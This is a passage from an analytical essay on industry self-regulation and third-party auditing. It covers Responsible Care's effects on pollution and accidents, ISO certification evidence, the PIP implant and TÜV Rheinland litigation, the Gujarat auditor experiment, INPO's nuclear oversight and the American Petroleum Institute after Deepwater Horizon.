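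The method fails if the instrument affects the outcome other than through participation in the programme. For instance, Dow's engineers might apply what they learned in New Jersey to the plant in Louisiana. That would make the Louisiana plant cleaner and the programme look more effective than it was, so it could not explain an unfavourable result. Companies with only one plant needed other instruments, including whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme began. These are harder to defend, because long-standing members may differ from other firms in ways that affect pollution.

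In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not distinguish the programme's average effect from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% cut in pollution per employee to a 12% increase. The version they published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, or 15.1% relative to the size of the plant. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. Because the estimate grew so much between the two versions, its exact size deserves less weight than the fact that neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

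The draft also reports that the programme's effect was worse at plants that had previously been cleaner, while some of the dirtiest may have made modest cuts. This complicates the idea that the programme was a smoke screen for dirty plants. Significant reductions appeared at only about 1% of member plants.

### Fewer serious accidents

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. They counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but they also tended to be larger and to use more hazardous processes.

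Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument for membership was the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic releases. Federal rules required companies to cut these pollutants anyway, so a firm that emitted a lot of them gave up less by joining. The equipment used to cut them cleans air as it leaves the plant and does little to prevent explosions or falls. Using this instrument, the researchers estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

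The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. It implies that without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. For accidents involving process safety or breaches related to the programme's codes, the implied rate is even higher, at 6.70. The two figures cannot both be right, because these accidents are a subset of the total. The results are also significant only at the lenient 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. Matching member plants with non-member plants that had similar measured characteristics gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Given the members' actual rate of 1.59, that would still be a cut of nearly 30%.

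Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to the costs and benefits of each improvement for companies. A serious accident brings damage, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention. The programme was well suited to getting their attention because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and face colleagues from leading firms at quarterly meetings. Cutting toxic releases usually means buying new equipment, and companies gained little from doing so because several of the chemicals were unregulated. Major accidents such as Bhopal also make the news and embarrass the whole industry, which routine releases rarely do, so members had more reason to press each other about accidents.

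Another possible explanation is that the two studies used different instruments and one of them may be flawed. King and Lenox's comparison supports the pollution result, but the accident study was the first of its kind.

### Compulsory certification

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that American law covered about 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Membership no longer did much to distinguish a company. In 2002 the association replaced the codes with a new management system and announced that outside certification would become compulsory. A vice president of the association pointed to the new system in reply to Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later cited a federal report that credited his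 and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

Certification began in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. Auditors from accredited firms visit a company's headquarters and plants. They certify it to a management-system standard by checking that it has procedures for setting goals and tracking progress, but they do not set a limit on its releases.

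Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at non-member plants over the same years. If both groups cut emissions by 20%, for example, the estimated effect of certification would be zero. On average, they found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

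These results do not prove that certification achieved nothing. Serious accidents are so rare that a moderate improvement could go undetected. Some companies may also have made their changes soon after the 2002 announcement, and a comparison that starts in 2005 would partly miss them. Both studies measure only what certification added to the existing programme, which may already have prevented many accidents. The emissions result is harder to dismiss, because plants report emissions every year and the members had more left to cut. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues found that member plants emitted more than non-member plants throughout.

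The audits may also cover fewer facilities than the three-year cycle suggests. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities are subject to outside audits, and the council's *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 audits since 2004. Auditing each of those facilities every three years would have taken about 8,000 audits, so auditors evidently visit only a sample.

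### The industry's own figures

The industry presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) describes its members as five times safer than American manufacturing and three times safer than the chemical industry overall. Their rate of recorded injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017. They have also reduced the most serious category of leaks, fires and explosions by 24%.

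These gains may well be real, but the comparisons don't account for the fact that members are larger than most chemical firms and might have been safer for their workers without the programme. A low rate of everyday injuries is also weak evidence about the risk of an explosion. The American Chemistry Council's *Chemical Safety Quick Facts* acknowledges that five federal agencies also regulate chemical facilities, so the improvements cannot all be attributed to the programme. The injury rate for contractors fell by only 11%. The council's safety page states that the association "cannot, and does not, independently verify" the data its members supply.

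The environmental figures are less impressive than they look. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports cuts since 2017 of 39% for sulphur oxides and 14% for greenhouse gases, but both figures measure emissions relative to output. If output grew by 20% while greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output fell by 14%, total emissions would rise by about 3%. The figure closest to what the economists studied is a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants, less than 1% a year. The association does not say how non-members did over the same period.

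King and Lenox argued that a voluntary code needs informed outsiders who can check a company's performance and penalise failure. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's peer reviews, which were backed by a government regulator. The 2005 reform brought in outsiders, but they checked procedures, so a company could pass without reducing its releases. The reform was therefore a weak test of whether outside verification works. Auditing actual releases and expelling companies that missed their targets might have worked better. The government's release inventory was the most useful check on the programme, because without it researchers could not have shown that members were cleaning up no faster than other companies.

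## Management-system certificates and who pays the auditor

When the American chemical association made outside certification compulsory, it borrowed a method already common in other industries. The best-known management-system standards are ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for the environment and ISO 45001 for workers' safety. ISO has since published a similar one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

### What the auditor checks

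To get an ISO 9001 certificate, a ladder factory must find out what its customers and the law require, write procedures for meeting those requirements, keep records and correct the causes of defects. An auditor reads the documents, then visits the factory, interviews staff and follows a sample of orders through the files. The auditor may look for proof that someone inspected the welds, that the gauges were accurate and that managers investigated a complaint about a cracked rung, but does not load a ladder until it breaks. Certification rules forbid the factory to print the certifier's mark on its ladders in a way that implies the ladders themselves are certified.

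The certificate covers how a factory controls its production, which a product test misses. Testing three ladders reveals little about the thousands the factory will make next year, while a working procedure for catching bad welds should protect all of them. Problems arise when buyers treat the certificate as a substitute for the test.

ISO 14001 works in the same way. According to the Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000), it covers the role of top management, the setting of objectives, training, documents and continual assessment, and aims at steady improvement rather than fixed discharge limits. The company chooses its own targets. A plant that plans only a slight reduction in its pollution can therefore hold a certificate, even if it pollutes much more than a plant that has never applied for one.

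OHSAS 18001, published in 1999, was the first workers' safety standard written for certification. ISO 45001 replaced it in 2018. Both require a company to identify hazards, decide how to control them and investigate accidents, but neither sets a maximum injury rate. ISHN's *Waiting on ISO* describes an OHSAS certificate as proof that a company has a system meeting all of the standard's "shall statements" and that an accredited outside firm has audited it.

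ISO does not certify companies. Each company chooses a certification firm and pays it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a full audit at the start and shorter ones each year, and the company usually knows the dates in advance.

### Whether certified companies do better

Certified companies often have better records than others, but as with Responsible Care, the difference could be a selection effect.

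Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tried to deal with this by matching. They used each company's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt ISO 9001 in a given year, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt. Only about 0.6% of companies in the matching data adopted the standard in a given year.

The study's matched sample had nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and the survivors grew faster than those in the comparison group. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so a small effect on injuries is unsurprising. The large difference in survival is harder to interpret because a certificate can win customers, but the adopters may also have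 had better managers, and company data rarely include management quality.

The best evidence on injuries concerns OHSAS 18001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) asked whether a standard that only requires procedures can identify safer workplaces. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes how they combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data on individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others, and after certification they had about 20% fewer cases than otherwise expected.

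Suppose ordinary workplaces have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, those about to seek certification have 4, and certification cuts this by 20% to 3.2. A buyer who compares certified suppliers with the rest sees a gap of 1.8 injuries, but certification caused only 0.8 of it. The other 1.0 is selection, because the workplaces that sought certification were already safer. The buyer may not mind, since certified suppliers are still safer. The distinction matters much more to a government that wants to make certification compulsory, because the part of the gap that comes from selection disappears once every company has to join. The 20% reduction may also shrink if reluctant companies do only what the auditor asks for.

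Even the 20% could partly reflect selection. A new safety director might buy better machine guards and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the certificate's estimated effect would then include the effect of the guards. BSI sells these certificates, and its *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* calls the result "astonishing" and extends it "by inference" to ISO 45001, which the study did not cover.

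Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also reported better safety after certification at 211 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and where trouble at one stage spread quickly to the next, which makes sense because informal habits are least adequate there. But sales growth, labour productivity and profits rose as well. It is not obvious how a safety standard would raise sales, so some of these companies may have applied for certification during good years.

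The evidence on pollution is more divided. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. They found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, despite the weak monitoring and penalties that the title refers to. In a companion article on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities also complied better with the law than they would have without certification. They accounted for each facility's past compliance and for the possibility that its environmental performance influenced its decision to join.

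These results are more favourable than those for Responsible Care's early years, when members assessed themselves. The outside audit plausibly explains the difference, though Vidovic and colleagues found no gain when Responsible Care added audits later. In the same year as Potoski and Prakash's articles, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak found no relationship between ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance. In 2018, Olivier Boiral and colleagues reviewed about 90 studies of the standard. Most of the studies reported benefits, but many relied on questionnaires answered by managers of certified companies, who had a reason to think the effort worthwhile.

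One explanation for the disagreement is that companies with identical certificates do very different things. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared certified facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly with others that had implemented it poorly. The thorough ones had better environmental performance after certification. A poor implementer might write procedures that nobody reads and update its records the week before the audit. The average benefit across both kinds of facility can therefore be modest or zero, depending on how many of each are in the sample.

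Auditors are supposed to notice this and withhold the certificate. They can be excused for missing some cases, because they see only a sample of records on a date the company knows in advance. They may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants that carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. To use it, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private firm that a member state authorises to assess products. PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. TÜV also examined the design file, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier NuSil.

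In October 2002 PIP began filling implants with a much cheaper, unapproved industrial-grade gel, and it continued for more than seven years. French health inspectors discovered the substitution during a two-day visit in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP's implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation, the French health ministry recommended removing them as a precaution.

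The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, described a major flaw in PIP's deception. The company deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but left its NuSil purchases, which fell sharply from 2002 to none in 2004. Yet in 2004 PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain NuSil gel, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department repeatedly between November 2004 and February 2009. A call to NuSil would have exposed the fraud, and so would a surprise visit, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming.

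TÜV argued that comparing gel purchases with implant numbers was harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, count only the implants that used it, and allow for stock left over from earlier years. Auditors who work by sampling do not do this unless they already suspect something, and TÜV maintained that PIP's reported rupture rate was in line with other manufacturers' until late 2009. This fairly describes how such audits normally work, but an auditor already looking at the purchasing records would hardly need complex accounting to notice that PIP had gone a year without ordering the main ingredient.

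The law did not clearly require TÜV to investigate the manufacturer. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the EU directive on medical devices. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. It had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from them.

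National courts then reached opposite results. German courts dismissed more than 240 claims, the last in 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV in February 2021 to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women.

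The Cour de cassation settled the question of fault in May 2023, ruling that TÜV had breached its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It held that the mismatch between gel and implants was itself evidence of non-compliance and should have prompted a surprise visit. But it sent the damages back to another court because the judges in Aix had blamed TÜV for every implant since April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the first audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004.

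TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that criminal courts had recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. That recognition doesn't rule out carelessness, since a certifier can be both deceived and careless. In January 2026 the Toulon court awarded 371 women, most of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports that the women's lawyer expects a series of such decisions over the next two years.

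PIP paid its own auditor, which may have contributed to the failure. Another ruling by the Cour de cassation (2023) on the same day gives this some support. Auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had found large and recurring departures from the approved quality system, in sterilisation and complaint handling. They played these down, recommended keeping the certificate and gradually grew closer to the manufacturer. But the courts did not have to decide whether a certifier paid by someone else would have done better, and announced visits and a narrow legal duty could have produced the same failure regardless of who paid.

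European reforms have dealt mainly with audit visits. A 2013 European Commission recommendation set benchmarks for unannounced audits, and a 2017 regulation made them compulsory at least once every five years. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came much closer to isolating the auditor's incentives. Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year and measures the plant's emissions to air and water.

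The scheme already had several safeguards that reformers usually propose. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed qualifications in engineering and science, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Everyone involved still considered the audits unreliable. Plants told the researchers that they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely read them, and industry asked the courts to abolish the audits because the regulator did nothing with them.

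The regulator approached researchers for help in 2009, according to the University of Chicago Urban Labs. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial that followed. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules and left the others to hire auditors as before.

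Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work, while the other plants paid their auditors about 24,000. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

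Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, where the limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants complied. The repeat measurements showed 59% of them over the limit. The auditors had also placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19%. Auditors who invented readings had reason to choose that range, because a plant just inside the limit attracts no attention.

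Across all the pollutants at these plants, about 56% of repeat readings were within the limits, but the auditors reported about 84%. The new rules cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 23, or roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as auditors reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Many audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare the same firm's reports under each set, and they found that firms were more truthful when the plant neither chose nor paid them. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent auditors, a problem that better training or stricter licensing might have fixed.

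A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. If plants' emissions followed a bell curve, that would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants.

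The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Auditors also earned nearly twice as much and knew that someone might check their work. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from a randomized comparison. The reforms probably depend on each other. Randomly assigning auditors to plants without re-checking their work would let an auditor take a bribe safely, and re-checks alone would leave plants free to look for the most lenient audit firm.

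In Gujarat, auditors known for leniency got more business because the firms that hired them wanted it, although economists had often argued before the trial that auditors' reputations would keep them honest. The same could happen with ISO certificates where a company's customers ask only whether it has one. It is less likely where a buyer who could lose from a lax audit knows which certifiers are strict and insists on one of them.

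Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. This would be harder to do in ISO certification because ISO standards are mostly voluntary. A plant in Gujarat risked closure if it refused its audit, but a company that dislikes its assigned ISO auditor can usually give up the certificate. Random assignment therefore suits certificates that the law requires, such as the one PIP needed for its implants, better than those that companies buy to impress customers.

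## Industry safety bodies in nuclear power and offshore drilling

American nuclear plants also pay for their own inspections, but they cannot choose a lenient inspector because a single private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspects every commercial plant in the country. Many of its inspectors come from other utilities. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission urged offshore drillers to create a similar body, but the oil industry set up a much weaker one with close ties to its lobbying organisation.

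### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They caught the problem in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered little harm. Nobody effectively warned the other plants of the same make. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

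Little radiation escaped, but the accident endangered every company that owned a reactor, because the public might not have tolerated a second accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees named this predicament in the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an island before the accident. Afterward, a badly run plant in one state threatened the business of a well-run plant a thousand miles away. This is a strong version of the club theory, since the members stood to lose their plants as well as their reputation.

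The Price-Anderson Act also tied the companies together financially. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant owner's insurance, all reactor owners must contribute. Devanney, a blogger who supports nuclear power, calls this a suicide pact and thinks it explains why the industry reacted so quickly. It was probably a secondary reason, because in 1979 the Act capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, far less than the cost of losing a plant.

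The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended stricter government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, in December 1979.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO answers to the companies it inspects. Its board has consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), which examined INPO as a model for the oil industry, gives the best short account of its methods. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

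A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were working plant staff who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the company under review. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where it watched operators handle simulated emergencies. Writing the report and going over it with INPO's president took another week or two. The inspectors avoided checklists because they did not want managers to aim at ticking boxes.

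INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to require a shutdown. At a conference each November, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, and one former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

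The grades also affect insurance premiums. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which may look at the grades and charges less for plants with good ones. No utility had ever left INPO, but one that did would have to show the insurer how it would obtain equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would soon discuss withdrawing cover.

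This removes much of the temptation that spoiled the Gujarat audits. A plant cannot hire a different inspector, and its owner's dues depend on how many reactors the company has, not on the plant's grade. A visiting engineer who overlooks a danger also puts his own employer at risk. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor, let it match the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot do. But inspectors from within the industry are less likely to catch a mistake that the whole industry is making.

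INPO has since added continuous monitoring. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, describes sorting plants into four categories by the data they report. Just under 70% are in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030.

INPO has no legal power over its members, but it notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. It also runs the accreditation of utilities' training programmes, which federal rules require. Five-person panels make the accreditation decisions, and three members of each panel must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

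### The Peach Bottom shutdown

In December 1984, when INPO's authority within the industry was still uncertain, its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO counted 431 shortfalls there, 141 of them in staff performance, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the company that its staff would not improve until management personally acknowledged the need for change.

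On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to Three Mile Island Alert, operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and having paper-ball fights. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned it as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the spill commission, the industry learned from this that INPO had real influence.

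The case also shows how much INPO needed the regulator. INPO's inspectors had reported the problems for more than two years, and its letters, meetings and extra visits had not solved them. Only the NRC could shut down the reactors. INPO's criticism had far more influence after the shutdown, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart and could hardly expect to get it while its own industry was calling the plan inadequate.

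### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The fleet produced about 56% of its maximum possible output in 1980 and has produced around 90% since the early 2000s. The spill commission also reports that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level.

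It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Economists could compare chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care, but every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, requiring better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans, and it stationed inspectors permanently at the plants. Utilities also learned from experience and closed some of their worst reactors.

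Nuclear operators also had commercial reasons to improve. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought up plants. In a 2012 study, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked these changes to a 10% increase in reactors' operating performance, mostly due to fewer and shorter outages.

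Most of the evidence in INPO's favour concerns how it works. Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, described safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. People inside the industry are well placed to say what made their managers act, but they cannot know what the accident rate would have been without INPO. Camacho also cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but a model cannot fully make up for the lack of a comparison group. Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit. INPO probably helped, because it addressed known weaknesses by sharing warnings and exposing poor performers to their peers, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

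### The hole at Davis-Besse

Fewer emergency shutdowns do not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes how workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel on 5 March 2002. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and corroded the thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure coolant. The hole had not disrupted the reactor's operation, so indicators such as emergency shutdowns would not have revealed it.

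INPO investigated, and someone leaked its confidential report to the *New York Times* that November. In the report, INPO blamed the owner, FirstEnergy, for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other utilities might be doing the same (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). This was a frank judgement of a member company, but INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades, and its inspections had not prevented the damage.

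The NRC, the public regulator, also failed at Davis-Besse. It had let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections, and GAO called the result the most serious safety issue at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) had praised the NRC's performance ratings for catching a decline at another plant, but said Davis-Besse showed them at their worst. The plant stayed closed for two years, and the NRC fined its owner more than $5 million.

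A task force on the incident found that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The finding is uncomfortable for INPO, which the utilities created partly to spread such experience. Two American reactors had suffered similar corrosion in 1987. A dozen European and Canadian plants had used a leak detection system for about ten years, but no American plant had one. An inspector on loan from another American plant would probably have shared the general belief that boric acid was under control.

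### Secret reports

INPO does not publish its evaluations or grades. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports INPO's view that staff would be less candid if the public could read what they said. INPO also said that publication would make utilities defensive and lead them to aim for the legal minimum, when it wanted them to go well beyond it. INPO's reasoning is plausible, especially for interviews with individual workers.

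Secrecy also reduced what the NRC told the public. The agency issued about 90 public safety notices a year, but over two years it decided not to issue about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. Much of the information was available in the plants' own incident reports, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other reactors. GAO recommended that the NRC issue the notices anyway.

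In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from the campaigners who had requested them. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the rule, the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish. INPO's voluntary status therefore helps keep its reports secret.

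Outsiders have occasionally been able to examine INPO's evaluations. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared them with the NRC's ratings at 56 facilities and reported many disagreements. At Davis-Besse, INPO had made five critical findings that January, but its summary mentioned only strengths. The NRC (1994) replied that the two assessments of the plant substantially agreed. It admitted missing one finding, about the accuracy of radiation badges, which it considered minor. The reply was fairly reassuring about safety but less so about the NRC's use of INPO's work, because the NRC also found that a supervisor who should have read INPO's report had not, and that similar lapses had occurred at other sites.

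Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists have also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outsiders cannot settle this while the grades are secret. Publishing them after, say, ten years would probably reduce candour only slightly, and would let researchers check whether plants with poor grades later had more incidents.

### The American Petroleum Institute's double role

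The American Petroleum Institute (API) has written technical standards since 1924, and ANSI accredits its process, according to API (2020). It is also the oil industry's main lobbying organisation. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, incorporated many of API's standards into its regulations by reference.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and ignited on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. The national commission that investigated concluded that lobbying had compromised the American Petroleum Institute's (API's) ability to set reliable safety standards. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could easily meet. Because the government relied on these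 standards, federal regulation had the same weaknesses.

The officials' remarks are suggestive, but the commission's chapter does not name the officials or compare API's standards one by one with better practice. The history of one standard is stronger evidence. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain began to require each operator to show how it would control its main hazards. The American regulator was also considering a safety-management requirement, but in late 1991 API asked it to wait while API wrote a standard. That standard, published in 1993, did not cover drilling rigs, an omission the commission complained about in a passage quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*. For years afterwards API argued that safety-management systems should remain voluntary. The government made them compulsory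 only after the Macondo blowout.

Many of API's members were already using such systems in the North Sea and Canada, so they knew the approach was feasible. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed this gap to differences in culture and regulation, though differences in the type of work may explain part of it.

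Federal rules also barely addressed two decisions that led to the blowout. They did not meaningfully regulate the testing of the cement that seals a well, and they did not cover the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. But requiring tests might not have prevented the disaster. Halliburton, the cement contractor, had tested its mixture in the laboratory, where it failed repeatedly, and the work went ahead anyway. An effective rule would have had to define a passing result and forbid the crew to continue without one.

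API objected that one incident should not cast doubt on a whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, but the commission listed 79 occasions between 1996 and 2009 when companies lost control of wells in the Gulf. Dozens of companies were involved.

### The proposal for an INPO for oil

The commission recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute to supplement government oversight. It did not think self-policing could work alone, and cited as a warning a voluntary programme under which big investment banks had assessed their own risks before the 2008 financial crisis.

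The commission gave three main reasons for thinking that an institute could succeed. An accident at one company hurts the whole industry, as Macondo had just shown. Oil companies could easily afford to pay for good inspectors, whose expertise the government would struggle to match. And the oil under federal waters belongs to the public, so the government could make membership a condition of drilling for it.

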